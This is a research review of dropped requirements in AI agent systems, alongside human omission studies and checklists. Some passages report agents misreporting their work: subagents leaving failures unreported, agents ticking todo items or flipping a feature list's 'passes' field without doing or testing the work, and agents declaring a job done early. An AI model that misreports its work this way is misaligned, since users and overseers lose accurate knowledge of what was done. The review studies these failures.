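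Subagents can also leave failures unreported. Stojanovska and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests for several facts that required a web search. In one run, a website blocked the subagent that was looking up economic growth rates. The subagent didn't report this to the orchestrator, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing subagents to report such failures helped only a little.

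Even when a report arrives, the orchestrator may not use it. One subagent reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because it believed the year was 2022. Orchestrators also added mistakes to their briefs. One mistook the novel *The Calamity Club* for a film and asked for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The subagent would have needed the original request to notice the mistake.

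### The case for delegation

Developers have good reasons to divide work despite these losses. A subagent that looks up one book doesn't have to process the web pages another subagent read about four other books. This keeps its input short, which should help because models can follow instructions less reliably in long texts and conversations. A subagent can also specialize, using only the tools and instructions it needs for its part of the task.

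A subagent may also have fewer requirements to meet at once, which can make up for some loss in handoffs. In Harada and colleagues' short writing tasks, GPT-4o met 85% of requirements when given ten together and 94% when given one at a time. If delegation produced the same gain, an orchestrator could lose up to about 10% of the requirements in handoffs before the benefit disappeared (0.94 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85). The 10% is only an illustration.

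Using an orchestrator with subagents had mixed results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the orchestrator and its subagents found 26 relevant facts about bank customers, compared with 16 for the single agent, but only 4 of the 26 remained after the handoffs. With gpt-4.1-mini, the orchestrator and its subagents found 18 facts, compared with 27 for the single agent.

In the web-search tests, Stojanovska and colleagues compared a single agent with an orchestrator that had to delegate every lookup. Delegation was less accurate in 21 of 32 comparisons, more accurate in 10 and equal in one. Both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy on facts old enough to be in the models' training data. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and delegation averaged 66%. Delegation could help more in longer tasks, because each request here covered only a handful of items and delegating them saved relatively little text.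 But handing out items one at a time also lowered accuracy in the folder tasks that Wu and colleagues tested.

Delegating to subagents may hurt the performance of strong models less. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% on AppSci-Bench with an orchestrator and subagents, compared with 51.7% in Claude Code, where one agent did the work. When the instructions also asked the agent to test and improve what it had built, Claude Code did better, scoring 59.1% compared with 44.7% for the orchestrator.

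### Free text, fields and quoted lists

An obvious remedy is to make the orchestrator write requirements in a fixed format. Chen and colleagues compared several formats in small simulated business tasks, such as configuring access to a computer system. In each task, the orchestrator reads a request with two mandatory requirements and some preferences, two subagents each propose part of the configuration, and a fourth agent merges the proposals. At least one requirement always depends on both parts, such as a limit on the sum of two settings, so neither subagent can meet it alone.

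They tested these handoffs:

- *Free text*: the orchestrator describes the requirements in prose.
- *Structured fields*: each requirement has its own entry in a JSON file.
- *Structured fields with a model checker*: a language model also compares the merged decision with the handoff.
- *Quoted list*: each entry contains an exact quotation from the request and a condition that a program can test. The program then checks the merged decision.

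When a checker finds a violation, the merging agent gets one chance to repair the decision. If the checker still finds a violation, the system makes no decision. Much of the study concerns attackers who tamper with the handoffs, but the results below come from runs without an attacker.

| Model | Handoff | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
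| Qwen3-8B | Structured fields | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fields, model checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Quoted list, program | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured fields | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fields, model checker | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Quoted list, program | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured fields | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
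| gemma-4-12b | Fields, model checker | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| gemma-4-12b | Quoted list, program | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, structured fields did only slightly better than free text, with violation rates of 56.2% and 62.5%. When another model shortened the handoff to at most 120 words, the rate rose to 75.0% with free text, an increase of six tasks out of 48, but did not change with structured fields.

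With the quoted list, violations appear to have fallen sharply for Qwen3-8B, mostly because the program caught bad decisions and often left the system with no decision at all. The list itself didn't lead to better decisions. Before any repair, 64.6% of the merged decisions broke a requirement, more than with structured fields. A user who gets no decision at least knows the work is unfinished, so the program does reduce silent failures.

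The other two models did worse with the quoted list. They already met nearly all requirements with structured fields, so the program had few mistakes to catch, and the more demanding format introduced new ones. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list. In other tasks, the list contained a wrong condition, which the program then enforced. All the models were small and were tested on 36 to 48 tasks each, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

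Extraction was unreliable even without an attacker. About 19% of Qwen3-8B's lists omitted or misstated the requirement that spanned both subagents. The model also often listed preferences as mandatory. When Chen and colleagues supplied correct lists, violations fell to zero and the share of tasks that met every requirement rose to 60.4%. In the remaining 39.6%, the agents failed to produce an acceptable decision even though no requirement was missing.

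Wang and colleagues also found that results depended on content in their privacy tests. A correct list of who could see each piece of information reduced leaks to 0 of 48 cases, but a corrupted version raised them back to 44.

### A program or a model as checker

Chen and colleagues also had a program and a language model check the same decisions against the same quoted lists. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the program caught 48 (78.7%) and the language model caught 36 (59.0%). All of these decisions came from Qwen3-8B in runs where an attacker had planted misleading text in a tool's results, so the rates could differ in ordinary use. The other models made too few bad decisions for a useful comparison.

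The program also raised fewer false alarms. In runs without an attacker, 28 decisions met every requirement, and the program wrongly flagged 12 fewer of them than the model did. A stronger model or a better prompt might narrow both gaps.

The program still missed about a fifth of the violations because it could test a decision only against the conditions the orchestrator had extracted. Such a program is also limited to conditions that code can evaluate. In the data-import example, a program could check item 7 by comparing the public functions before and after the change, and item 8 by comparing the closing list with the files that changed. For item 6, it could detect whether the manual had changed, but not whether the new text described the `--strict` flag correctly.

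## Human omission errors in procedural work

People also leave out steps in jobs they know well and then believe they have finished. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied this for decades, mostly in settings such as aircraft hangars, cockpits and operating theatres, where a missed step can kill someone. Researchers working on AI agents have borrowed some of their ideas, including prospective memory and the checklist. How well these ideas apply to agents depends on what the human evidence shows and how much of it is specific to human memory.

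### How common omissions are

The British psychologist James Reason did much of the early work on omission errors. In *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders* (2002), he argued that leaving out a necessary step is the most common kind of human error.

Reason found that omissions made up 56% of aircraft maintenance errors, incorrect installation 30%, wrong parts 8% and other errors 6%, according to *Error due to Individual Practices and Habits* (2019), an online guide to maintenance errors. In one of the guide's examples, a Boeing 737 lost oil from both engines because nobody had refitted two covers after an inspection.

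The 56% is a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how often mechanics skip a step. They would omit about one step in 1,800 if they made one error in every 1,000 steps, and about one in 180 if they made one in every 100.

In *Human Performance Problems in Maintenance*, Reason and Alan Hobbs use a bolt with eight nuts to explain why maintenance work is prone to error. The nuts can come off in only one order, and each removal exposes the next nut. They can go back on in 40,320 orders (8 × 7 × … × 1), only one of which is right. Nothing on the bolt shows which, so the mechanic has to remember the order or look it up. Hobbs also asked experienced mechanics about 86 safety incidents, and they said more than half had happened before. This suggests that certain tasks cause omissions no matter who does them, and that careless individuals are only a small part of the problem.

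In a later book chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason describes four stages at which an omission can begin: planning the action, storing the intention until the right moment, carrying out the action and checking progress. Love, Davis and colleagues, in *It's Not Just About Bricks and Mortar*, used Reason's classification to sort 85 omissions from interviews with 59 people who worked in construction, mining, and oil and gas.

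| Type of omission | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The person leaves the step out on purpose | 51 (60%) |
| Slip | The step drops out while the person is doing the work, or a check misses the gap | 14 (16%) |
| Lapse | The person means to do the step but doesn't remember it in time | 13 (15%) |
| Mistake | The plan never included the step | 7 (8%) |

Most of these omissions were deliberate. One interviewee said that teams sometimes skip design reviews when the schedule gets tight and try to manage the risk later. The 60% is not a reliable estimate for the industry, because interviewees relied on memory, and a review they chose to skip is easier to recall than a step they forgot. But it shows that an omission isn't always a failure of memory. A reminder could have helped with the 13 lapses, but it would probably have done little for an engineer who skipped a review because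 the fee didn't cover it.

### The page left on the glass

Reason thought it more practical to study the steps that people omit than the mental process behind each omission, which even the person who made the error often can't identify. Love and colleagues list six features, from Reason and others, that make a step easy to omit:

- The step requires the person to keep a lot in mind.
- Nothing in the previous step prompts it.
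- It repeats an earlier step. The second of two similar steps is the one people tend to skip.
- The object it involves is out of sight.
- It comes near the end, when the person is already thinking about the next job.
- It departs from the person's usual routine.

When one step has several of these features, their effects add up.

Reason's standard example of an omission is leaving the last original in a photocopier. Suppose someone copies a ten-page document one sheet at a time. To copy each page after the first, they have to lift the lid and take the previous page off the glass. By the tenth page they have removed nine originals without a mistake, so they clearly know how. But the tenth removal comes at the end of the task, when no next page forces it, the last copy in the tray makes the job look finished, and the original is hidden under the lid.

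In a summary for the journal that published Reason's paper, Albert reports that 95 people rated 15 possible omissions in photocopying. They rated leaving the last original behind as the most common, as Reason had predicted from the features of the step. The study measured people's opinions and did not count how often they left originals behind. People may remember an embarrassing mistake more easily than a more frequent one.

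Reason also set out five criteria for a good reminder. It should catch the person's attention at the critical moment, be close to the step in time and place, say when and where to act, say what to do, and help the person keep track of the steps already done. When 147 students listed how they remembered things, the most common methods were sticky notes, diary entries and lists. A diary entry that says "collect original" has the right content, but it is in a bag when the last copy comes out of the photocopier. A notice beside the tray works better because the person is already looking there.

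### Errors after the main goal

Psychologists call the photocopier mistake a postcompletion error. The person achieves the main goal of a task but omits a remaining step, such as taking the change from a vending machine or closing the fuel cap after filling the tank.

In *A Working Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (1997), Byrne and Bovair studied the error of omitting a step that remains after the main goal is achieved. Participants learned to operate a simulated spaceship. In one procedure, the main goal was to destroy a target, after which they had to switch off a tracking system before leaving the screen. To load their memory, participants also had to keep track of spoken letters while they worked. They omitted the final step more often than their general error rate would predict, and a heavier memory load made the omission more likely.

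They explained this with a computer model of working memory, in which every goal and step has a level of activation and the total available is limited. The model works as follows:

1. While the main goal is active, it passes activation to the steps that serve it.
2. Once the person achieves the goal, that supply stops.
3. The activation of any remaining step begins to fade.
4. If memory has little else to hold, the step stays active long enough for the person to do it. If memory is full, the step fades first and the person moves on.

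This explains why people make the error only sometimes, which a gap in their knowledge would not explain. It also implies that a step is at risk more because it comes after the goal than because it is last in the list. Many cash machines return the card before they dispense the money. Taking the card is then a step on the way to the goal, so people are less likely to leave it behind.

The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The model and the participants made the same error under similar conditions, but another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

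### Interruptions and delayed intentions

Altmann and Trafton's memory-for-goals model (2002) extends the idea of activation to interrupted work, proposing that a person acts on whichever goal is most active. *A registered report on interruptions during visual search* summarizes three factors that determine which goal that is: interference from older goals, strengthening of the current goal to overcome that interference, and cues that can bring back a faded goal. An interruption stops the strengthening unless the person rehearses the goal during it. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* explains that the person may then resume at the wrong place and skip or repeat a step.

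In the photocopier example, having to copy the next page reminds the person to remove the current one, but there is no such reminder after the last page. The model also predicts that the timing of an interruption matters, because people normally rely on each step to prompt the next. An interruption just before the final step breaks that link, and in experiments it causes more postcompletion errors than an interruption anywhere else in the task.

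Researchers who study prospective memory, including Einstein and McDaniel, also study this difficulty. In *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, Dismukes and Nowinski say prospective memory involves an intention to act later, a delay, and no explicit prompt when the time comes. One of their examples is an air traffic controller in Los Angeles who forgot an aircraft she had waiting on a runway. If asked, she could almost certainly have said what she planned to do with it, but nothing brought the plan to mind when she needed it.

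Finstad (2006) cites an experiment by Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues in which an interruption of only 15 seconds made people more likely to forget an intention. In a later experiment, a small blue dot in the corner of the screen overcame the effect. The dot contained no instructions, so participants must still have known what they had to do.

Interruptions also do more harm when they are demanding or come late. *Huh, what did they say again?* found this in a test where people listened to words and recalled them later. The researchers suggest that a late interruption is worse because the person has more to keep in mind by then. This is only supporting evidence, because the test measured word recall rather than how well people carry out a procedure.

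Many people compensate for forgetting by writing things down. In *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, participants set more reminders when they had more to remember or when the task was more distracting, and those who set more reminders carried out more of their intentions. The reminders may have helped, or the more conscientious participants may have done more of both.

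### Cockpit checklists

Experienced pilots sometimes forget steps even though they have checklists. In several airline accidents, crews omitted a simple action they had performed correctly on thousands of flights. One pilot forgot it, the other didn't notice, and the checklist didn't reveal the omission.

*Safety in Healthcare* describes three of the defences airlines use against forgetting. A checklist contains only the few items that would be dangerous to miss at a given stage of the flight. A "flow" is a set of actions that each pilot always performs in the same order, so that each action prompts the next. An alarm sounds if, for example, the crew applies takeoff power with the aircraft in the wrong configuration.

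*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes how crews use checklists, based on flight observations, pilot interviews and accident reports. Crews sometimes answered from memory, ran several items together, or replied with what they expected to see without looking at the instrument. After an interruption, a crew could lose its place and resume too far down the list. Degani and Wiener recommended putting the most critical items first, where an interruption is less likely to cause a crew to miss them, and ending with a spoken call that the checklist is complete.

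Two accidents show different ways a checklist can fail. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit never ran the checklist that included the wing flaps, and took off without extending them. The crash killed 156 people. In 1988, a Delta crew in Dallas ran the checklist, but when the flight engineer called out the flaps, the first officer replied with the correct setting even though the flaps were not extended. That crash killed 14 people. The takeoff alarm did not sound in either case.

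The Delta crew's mistake is more troubling for anyone who hopes a checklist will prevent omissions, because the spoken answers sounded like a proper check. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi describe an airline procedure that made this kind of failure easy. After starting the engines, the first officer performed a short checklist silently and from memory, then announced it complete. The captain could not tell whether the first officer had checked every item. To reduce omissions, Loukopoulos and colleagues recommend changing procedures so that pilots handle fewer tasks at once and have fewer actions to remember for later.

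This evidence shows how checklists fail, but not how often they prevent an omission. Almost every airline crew uses them, so there is no comparable group of crews without them.

### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Hospitals adopted checklists more recently, so results before and after could be compared. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items in three parts, used before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied 101 hospitals after the province had pushed them to adopt checklists.

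| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals but by less than a tenth in Ontario, where the change was not statistically significant. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. This rules out an effect in Ontario as large as the one in the first study, but it doesn't prove that checklists are useless.

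Ontario may have improved less partly because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate afterwards. Neither study had a control group, and staff in the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching. Being watched and other changes at the time could both have contributed to the improvement.

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued instead that the checklist probably failed there because teams weren't really using it, even though hospitals reported very high compliance. Proper use takes training and time, and a team can tick every box without checking anything. This is plausible, and the Delta accident shows that it can happen. But the same argument could explain away any disappointing result. And if busy teams tend to just tick boxes when an authority requires a checklist, that is part of the requirement's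 effect.

Deaths are an indirect measure of omissions, because a patient can survive a forgotten step or die even when the team does everything right. Haynes and colleagues also recorded whether teams performed six specific safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. Teams did all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. If the steps were independent and equally likely to be done, this rise in the all-met rate would correspond to a rise from about 84% to 91% for each step (0.84^6 ≈ 0.35 and 0.91^6 ≈ 0.57). The improvement is substantial, but even with the checklist, teams missed at least one of the six steps for 43% of patients.

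Checklists address only some errors. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, a guide to safety checklists in clinics, presents checklists as a way to reduce slips and omissions in routine work, which it distinguishes from mistakes in judgment or understanding.

### Terminal steps in people and agents

The human research suggests that agents are likely to drop the steps that remain once the main work is done. The evidence from models is mixed. One model in Mittal's tests and one in Gamage's often missed a required ending, but in the simulated business tasks, agents that had met every local goal almost never failed on the final delivery.

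These tests also don't distinguish a step that comes last from one that comes after the main goal is met, and Byrne and Bovair's account is about the second kind. In the data-import example, the agent could reasonably regard working code and passing tests as the main goal. It dropped the manual and the list of changed files, which both come after that point. But it also forgot a caller in a script, which was part of the main work. A direct test would give agents the same requirement in two versions of a task, one where they must meet it before the tests can pass and one where they can meet it only afterwards. None of the agent studies described so far did this, so the resemblance to postcompletion errors is still mostly an analogy.

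### Load and forgetting

The effect of load is better established. People omit more steps when they have more to keep in mind, and in many experiments models meet a smaller share of requirements when the list is longer or the prompt contains extra work. Mittal also found that adding a formatting rule to a single arithmetic problem lowered accuracy on the arithmetic itself, from 93% to 86% for o4-mini, from 88% to 84% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 94% to 83% for Llama 3.3 70B. The rule made almost no difference on trivia questions. Psychologists report a similar effect in people, who can do worse at their current task while remembering to do something later.

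Mittal's most dramatic figure, a fall from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, is less convincing. It compares one arithmetic problem without a formatting rule to three problems with a formatting rule. The same model scored 54% with five problems, so something other than load must have affected the result with three. Compliance with the formatting rules didn't change steadily with load either. DeepSeek followed them in 78.5% of responses with one added problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five.

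People and models may omit steps for different reasons. A person's memory of an instruction fades, whereas a model processes all the preceding text each time it produces a word, unless the scaffold has removed or shortened that text. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) tested what makes a model worse at using earlier text. He gave GPT-J, a small model, a list of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some other text, and then a sentence about Paul to complete. Accuracy fell slowly when the text in between was "Humpty Dumpty" repeated many times. It fell much more when that text was ten new facts, especially facts about the same people, even though they didn't contradict the original ones.

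Distance had some effect, but similar information had a larger one. Psychologists have found much the same in people, whose forgetting seems to be caused more by interference than by decay. Janik argues that models probably learn such patterns from the structure of human writing, in which case the similarity doesn't come from a shared mechanism. The result suggests that an agent may be more likely to drop a requirement because of similar or outdated requirements than because of a long stretch of unrelated output, though GPT-J is far weaker than the models in today's agents, and completing a sentence is much simpler than following an instruction.

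Being able to reread an instruction also helps less than it seems to. The crews in Detroit and Dallas could have reread their checklists at any time, and the controller in Los Angeles could have said what she intended, but nothing prompted them to check. In Li and colleagues' tests, coding agents also failed requirements they could explain, but researchers haven't shown that those failures have anything in common with human memory lapses.

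Interruptions are even harder to compare between people and agents. An interrupted person loses their place because they keep track of what they have done in their head. An agent's earlier actions are normally written in its context, so a user's message in the middle of a task doesn't erase them. Some of that record does disappear when the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, which makes summarization a closer parallel to human interruption. No experiment described here has measured whether an agent is more likely to drop a final requirement when summarization happens just before that requirement is due.

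### Reminders and deliberate omissions

Restating every rule in MMMT-IF helped models much more than Mittal's general reminder did. One explanation, based on Reason's criteria, is that a good reminder has to include what needs to be done.

Reminders help people and models in different ways, however. The blue dot worked with no content because the participants already knew what to do and only needed a cue. The restated rules gave the model text to work from. A reminder at the end of a prompt also comes before the model begins its answer, while people see Reason's notice by the photocopier tray when the step is due. For an agent, the equivalent would be a message after the tests pass and before the final report. A failing test is a good reminder because it appears at the right time and is hard to ignore, but it only covers requirements that someone has written a test for.

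Reminders help less when people omit something on purpose. Most omissions in the construction interviews were violations of this kind. The closest parallel in agents is specification satisficing, and rereading the task hardly reduced failures in Wang and Zhang's test. But the motives differ, because the engineers were short of time and money, and nothing suggests that the agents were.

The checklist studies are most useful here as a warning about how to measure success. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist, and the Delta first officer gave the right answer about the flaps, but neither response proved that the steps had been done. A checklist that an agent fills in for itself can fail in the same way, because the agent can tick an item without completing it.

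## Trials of todo lists and requirement checklists

Many coding agents keep a todo list and tick items off as they go. This could help keep postponed requirements from being dropped, because the list stays available after the conversation has moved on. How much it helps probably depends on who writes the list, what goes on it, and what the scaffold does when the agent tries to stop with items still open.

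### How a todo tool works

The model updates its todo list by calling a tool, just as it does to edit a file. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, an item goes through these stages:

1. The model identifies a piece of work and adds it to the list as "pending".
2. It changes the item to "in progress" when it starts the work.
3. It marks the item "completed" when it has finished.
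4. It deletes an item it no longer needs.

Claude creates a list when the user's request contains several items, and for most tasks with three or more distinct actions. The data-import request, with its eight items, meets both conditions.

In older versions, each call to the tool rewrote the whole list. From version 2.1.142, Anthropic replaced it with separate tools that add one item, change one item or return the current list. This could affect omissions, because any item the model leaves out when it rewrites the whole list disappears. With separate tools, an item stays until the model marks it as deleted, and the log records the deletion. The model can also read the list back after the scaffold has replaced older messages with a summary.

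OpenDev also uses the list to decide whether the agent may stop. Bui describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. For a task that needs planning, a subagent that can read files but not change them writes a plan. The plan includes the files to modify, the steps, and criteria for verifying the result.
2. The user approves the plan or asks for changes.
3. The main agent works through the steps and tracks them on the list. Subagents can't edit the list, because in early versions they sometimes tried to update it at the same time as the main agent.
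4. If the agent tries to finish while items are open, the scaffold adds a message that names them.
5. After two of these messages, the scaffold lets the agent stop anyway.

The agent can also call a completion tool with a summary and a status of success or failure, and the scaffold again checks for open items. Messages are limited because some early reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them.

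Bui added the reminders after seeing agents in sessions of more than 15 tool calls gradually stop following their initial instructions. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit did so for a while and then stopped. He reports that well-timed reminders fixed this and also stopped agents from finishing too early. The reminders worked better when the scaffold sent them as user messages rather than system messages. His report is a developer's account of building a product, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

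The reminder has most of the features Reason recommended, since it lists what is missing and appears just before the agent stops. *SkillHorizon* only asked agents to confirm that they wanted to submit. A message listing the unfinished pages or bookings might have kept more agents from submitting too early, but the benchmark didn't test one.

### Steps and requirements

A todo list contains the steps an agent plans to take. A requirement checklist has one checkable entry for each thing the instruction asks for. The two can look alike, but they cover different things. Here is how both might look for the data-import program:

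| Requirement | Agent's todo list | Requirement checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rename the function | Rename `parse_row` and update callers | The function is now called `parse_record` |
| 2. Update callers in three files | (same item) | All three files call `parse_record` |
| 3. Add `--strict` | Add the `--strict` flag | With the flag on, the import stops at the first malformed line |
| 4. Keep the old format working | – | A file in the old format still imports |
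| 5. Write tests | Write and run tests | Tests for the flag exist and pass |
| 6. Update the documentation | Update the documentation | The manual describes the flag |
| 7. Change no public interface | – | Public functions have the same names and arguments as before |
| 8. List the changed files | – | The final message names every changed file |

The todo list is a sensible plan, but it omits three of the eight requirements. Two of them, keeping the old format and leaving the public interface alone, aren't steps, so they don't naturally appear in a plan. The agent also can't tick off a prohibition for good, because a later edit can still break it. The third, the closing list of files, is part of the final message, which an agent may not think of as work.

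### How a fully ticked list can leave work undone

Suppose the agent ticks all of its todo items. It could still have left a requirement unmet in several ways:

- **The requirement was never on the list.** The agent writes its final message without naming the changed files. The scaffold finds no open items, so it lets the agent stop.
- **Two requirements became one item.** The agent renames the function, updates the callers in two files and ticks "Rename `parse_row` and update callers". The item no longer mentions that there are three files.
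- **The agent ticked an item without doing the work.** It changes a few comments in the code and ticks "Update the documentation", or ticks every remaining item at once before finishing.
- **The list was out of date.** Halfway through, the developer asks for the flag to be called `--fail-fast`. The agent has already updated the manual and ticked that item, so it changes the name in the code and leaves the old one in the manual.

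A requirement checklist should prevent omissions and merged items, but only if it is complete. The lists that Chen and colleagues' small models extracted were sometimes incomplete. Even with a complete checklist, an agent can tick an item too early or rely on an old tick. In Feng and colleagues' staged tasks, some requirements that had already passed failed a later check, and an old tick would hide that failure.

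An agent can also weaken a requirement when it writes the list. In Wang and Zhang's example, an agent that interpreted "preserving structured fields" loosely might write "merge the new data into the original input", do that, and honestly tick the item. Comparing the work with the list would not reveal the weakened requirement.

A list could even cause an omission. OpenDev also sends a reminder when an agent keeps working after ticking off every item. This may stop the agent from tinkering with finished work, but if the list is missing an item, the reminder could make the agent stop just before reaching that item.

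Users can guard against dropped requirements with little effort by reading the list before work starts. A developer who reads the todo list above might notice that it doesn't mention the public interface. OpenDev's plan approval gives users this chance, though it won't help if they approve the plan without reading it.

### Feature lists for long projects

Some projects are too long for a single context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the work continues in a new session with no memory of the previous one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes how, as a result, an agent in a later session would look at a partly built program, see that a lot of it worked, and declare the job done.

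Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write a long list of features. From a prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai", it produced more than 200. One entry is "New chat button creates a fresh conversation". It lists five steps for checking this, from opening the main page to confirming that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. Each feature also has a `passes` field, initially set to false. The scaffold also keeps a progress log and a history of changes for later sessions to read.

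This is more like a requirement checklist than a todo list. An agent could tick "add a new chat button" as soon as it had written the code, whereas this entry describes what a user should be able to do and how to test it. The list also shows a new session what is still missing, so the agent doesn't have to judge progress from how finished the program looks.

The entries are still text in a file, so an agent can change false to true without running the steps, or delete a feature. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, reports that the team stored the list as JSON because models were less likely to overwrite it than Markdown, but that the format alone doesn't prevent damaging edits.

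Most of the 200 features are also the model's own interpretation of a very short prompt. If the first session leaves out a feature the user didn't mention, the agent hasn't dropped a stated requirement. The method would be more relevant to dropped requirements if the user wrote detailed instructions and the first session copied each requirement into the file. The published example doesn't show how accurately a model would do that.

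Anthropic later compared a single agent with a three-agent system on a prompt for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, character behaviors and a playable test mode. In the three-agent system, one agent expanded the prompt into 16 features, a second built them in ten stages, and a third tested the program. Before each stage, the building and testing agents agreed on the criteria for completing it. The third stage alone had 27 criteria for the level editor.

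The single agent's program looked complete, but its characters didn't respond to input, so the game couldn't be played. The larger system produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison is weak evidence about lists, because the larger system also used separate agents for planning and testing. The single agent's main failure also wasn't a dropped requirement as defined here, since it had built the test mode but the connection between the characters and the game was broken.

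Anthropic learned more by removing parts of the system, though these tests were still informal. When it cut many parts at once, the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so it then removed them one at a time. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, it dropped the separate stages because it expected that the model could now organize the work itself. It kept the planning agent because, without it, the building agent started work without writing a specification and produced a program with fewer features. Writing down the features first therefore seems to make an agent attempt more, but the user hadn't asked for many of the extra features.

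### Trials with and without a list

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, ran a more controlled test of tools for taking notes. They started with a coding agent that had only a command line, and added one of two tools:

- A *scratchpad*, in which the agent could write anything it liked.
- A *hypothesis tracker*, in which it could record a possible explanation of the bug, its confidence in it, and later whether it was right.

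One trial tested two tools that are similar to a todo list, in that the agent writes text and the tool stores it. Three models each tried to fix 65 reported issues, with ten runs for each issue in each tool setup. The share of successful runs was similar with and without the tools.

They also measured consistency, the chance that five runs picked at random from the ten would all succeed. A model that fixes an issue in 8 of 10 runs scores only 22%, because just 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failure. The table shows the averages.

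| Model | Command line only | With scratchpad | With hypothesis tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 4.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.0% | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6% | 27.9% | 31.5% |

Consistency was slightly lower with the scratchpad for all three models, including in groups of seven and nine runs. The differences are too small to show that the scratchpad did harm. The largest, 2.2 points, equals about 1.4 of the 65 issues going from certain success to certain failure. The hypothesis tracker had mixed results.

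Xu and colleagues also looked at how the models used the tools. Having somewhere to write didn't change how the models approached the problem. Their scratchpad notes were often very close to the reasoning they produced without a scratchpad. The hypothesis tracker was meant to help them compare several hypotheses, but in most runs they recorded only one or never used it.

This makes it less likely that a todo list helps simply by getting the agent to write its plan down. But Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple tools that add no memory and enforce nothing. OpenDev's list does enforce something, because the scaffold intervenes when the agent tries to stop with open items. Fixing one reported issue also tends to involve few separate requirements, so the notes may have had little chance to prevent dropped requirements. The researchers repeated some of their other comparisons on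 tasks that included adding new features, but they didn't repeat the comparisons involving these two tools.

*CoDA* (2025) tested an actual todo list, which several agents shared for high-level planning as they worked together to make charts from data. The system's developers ran it with and without the list on a set of charting tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the list was necessary. But they compared overall scores, which don't show whether the charts had fewer missing elements or were better in some other way. A shared list also helps several agents coordinate, so the result may not apply to one agent working alone.

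Neither trial measured dropped requirements. Three experiments on other questions come closer, because the researchers gave agents a correct list and checked specific outcomes. In Vasudevan and colleagues' experiment, a list of working steps helped the agents a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' tests, correct requirement lists eliminated violations, but the agents often reached no acceptable decision. Wang, Fu and colleagues also gave agents correct requirement lists, and most of the submitted projects still failed the new request.

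A correct list can help, but the agent may still not do everything on it. An agent that writes its own list can leave out the requirements it is most likely to drop, so it would probably benefit less.

### What a list costs

Updating a todo list can use many input tokens, even though the list itself is short. A model normally receives the whole conversation again at every step, so a separate step to tick off one item uses as much input as any other. In Xu and colleagues' command-line runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 74 steps and 2.14 million input tokens, or about 29,000 tokens per step.

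To manage an eight-item list in a run like that, an agent would need at least nine calls if each call rewrote the whole list. One call would create the list and start the first item, and one more per item would finish it and start the next. With separate calls to create, start and finish each item, the agent would need 24. If each call were a separate step, the list would add about 260,000 input tokens (12%) in the first design and 690,000 (32%) in the second.

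The real cost should be lower, because a model can make several calls in one step and some providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Bui estimates a saving of about 88% on the part of the system prompt that the provider stores for reuse. The extra cost may well be worth it for a long task with many requirements if the list prevents even one or two omissions, but probably not for a request with only two requirements.

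### A trial that would count dropped requirements

A better trial would give the same model the same tasks under several conditions, changing only the list:

1. The agent has no list.
2. It has a scratchpad, to account for the effect of extra writing.
3. It writes its own todo list, which has no effect on when it can stop.
4. It writes its own todo list, and the scaffold names any open items when it tries to stop.
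5. It extracts a requirement checklist from the instruction, with the same rule for stopping.
6. The researchers supply a correct requirement checklist, with the same rule for stopping.

Comparing conditions 3 and 4 would show whether the stopping rule matters. Comparing 4 and 5 would show whether listing requirements works better than listing steps, and comparing 5 and 6 would show how much worse agents do when they write the checklist themselves.

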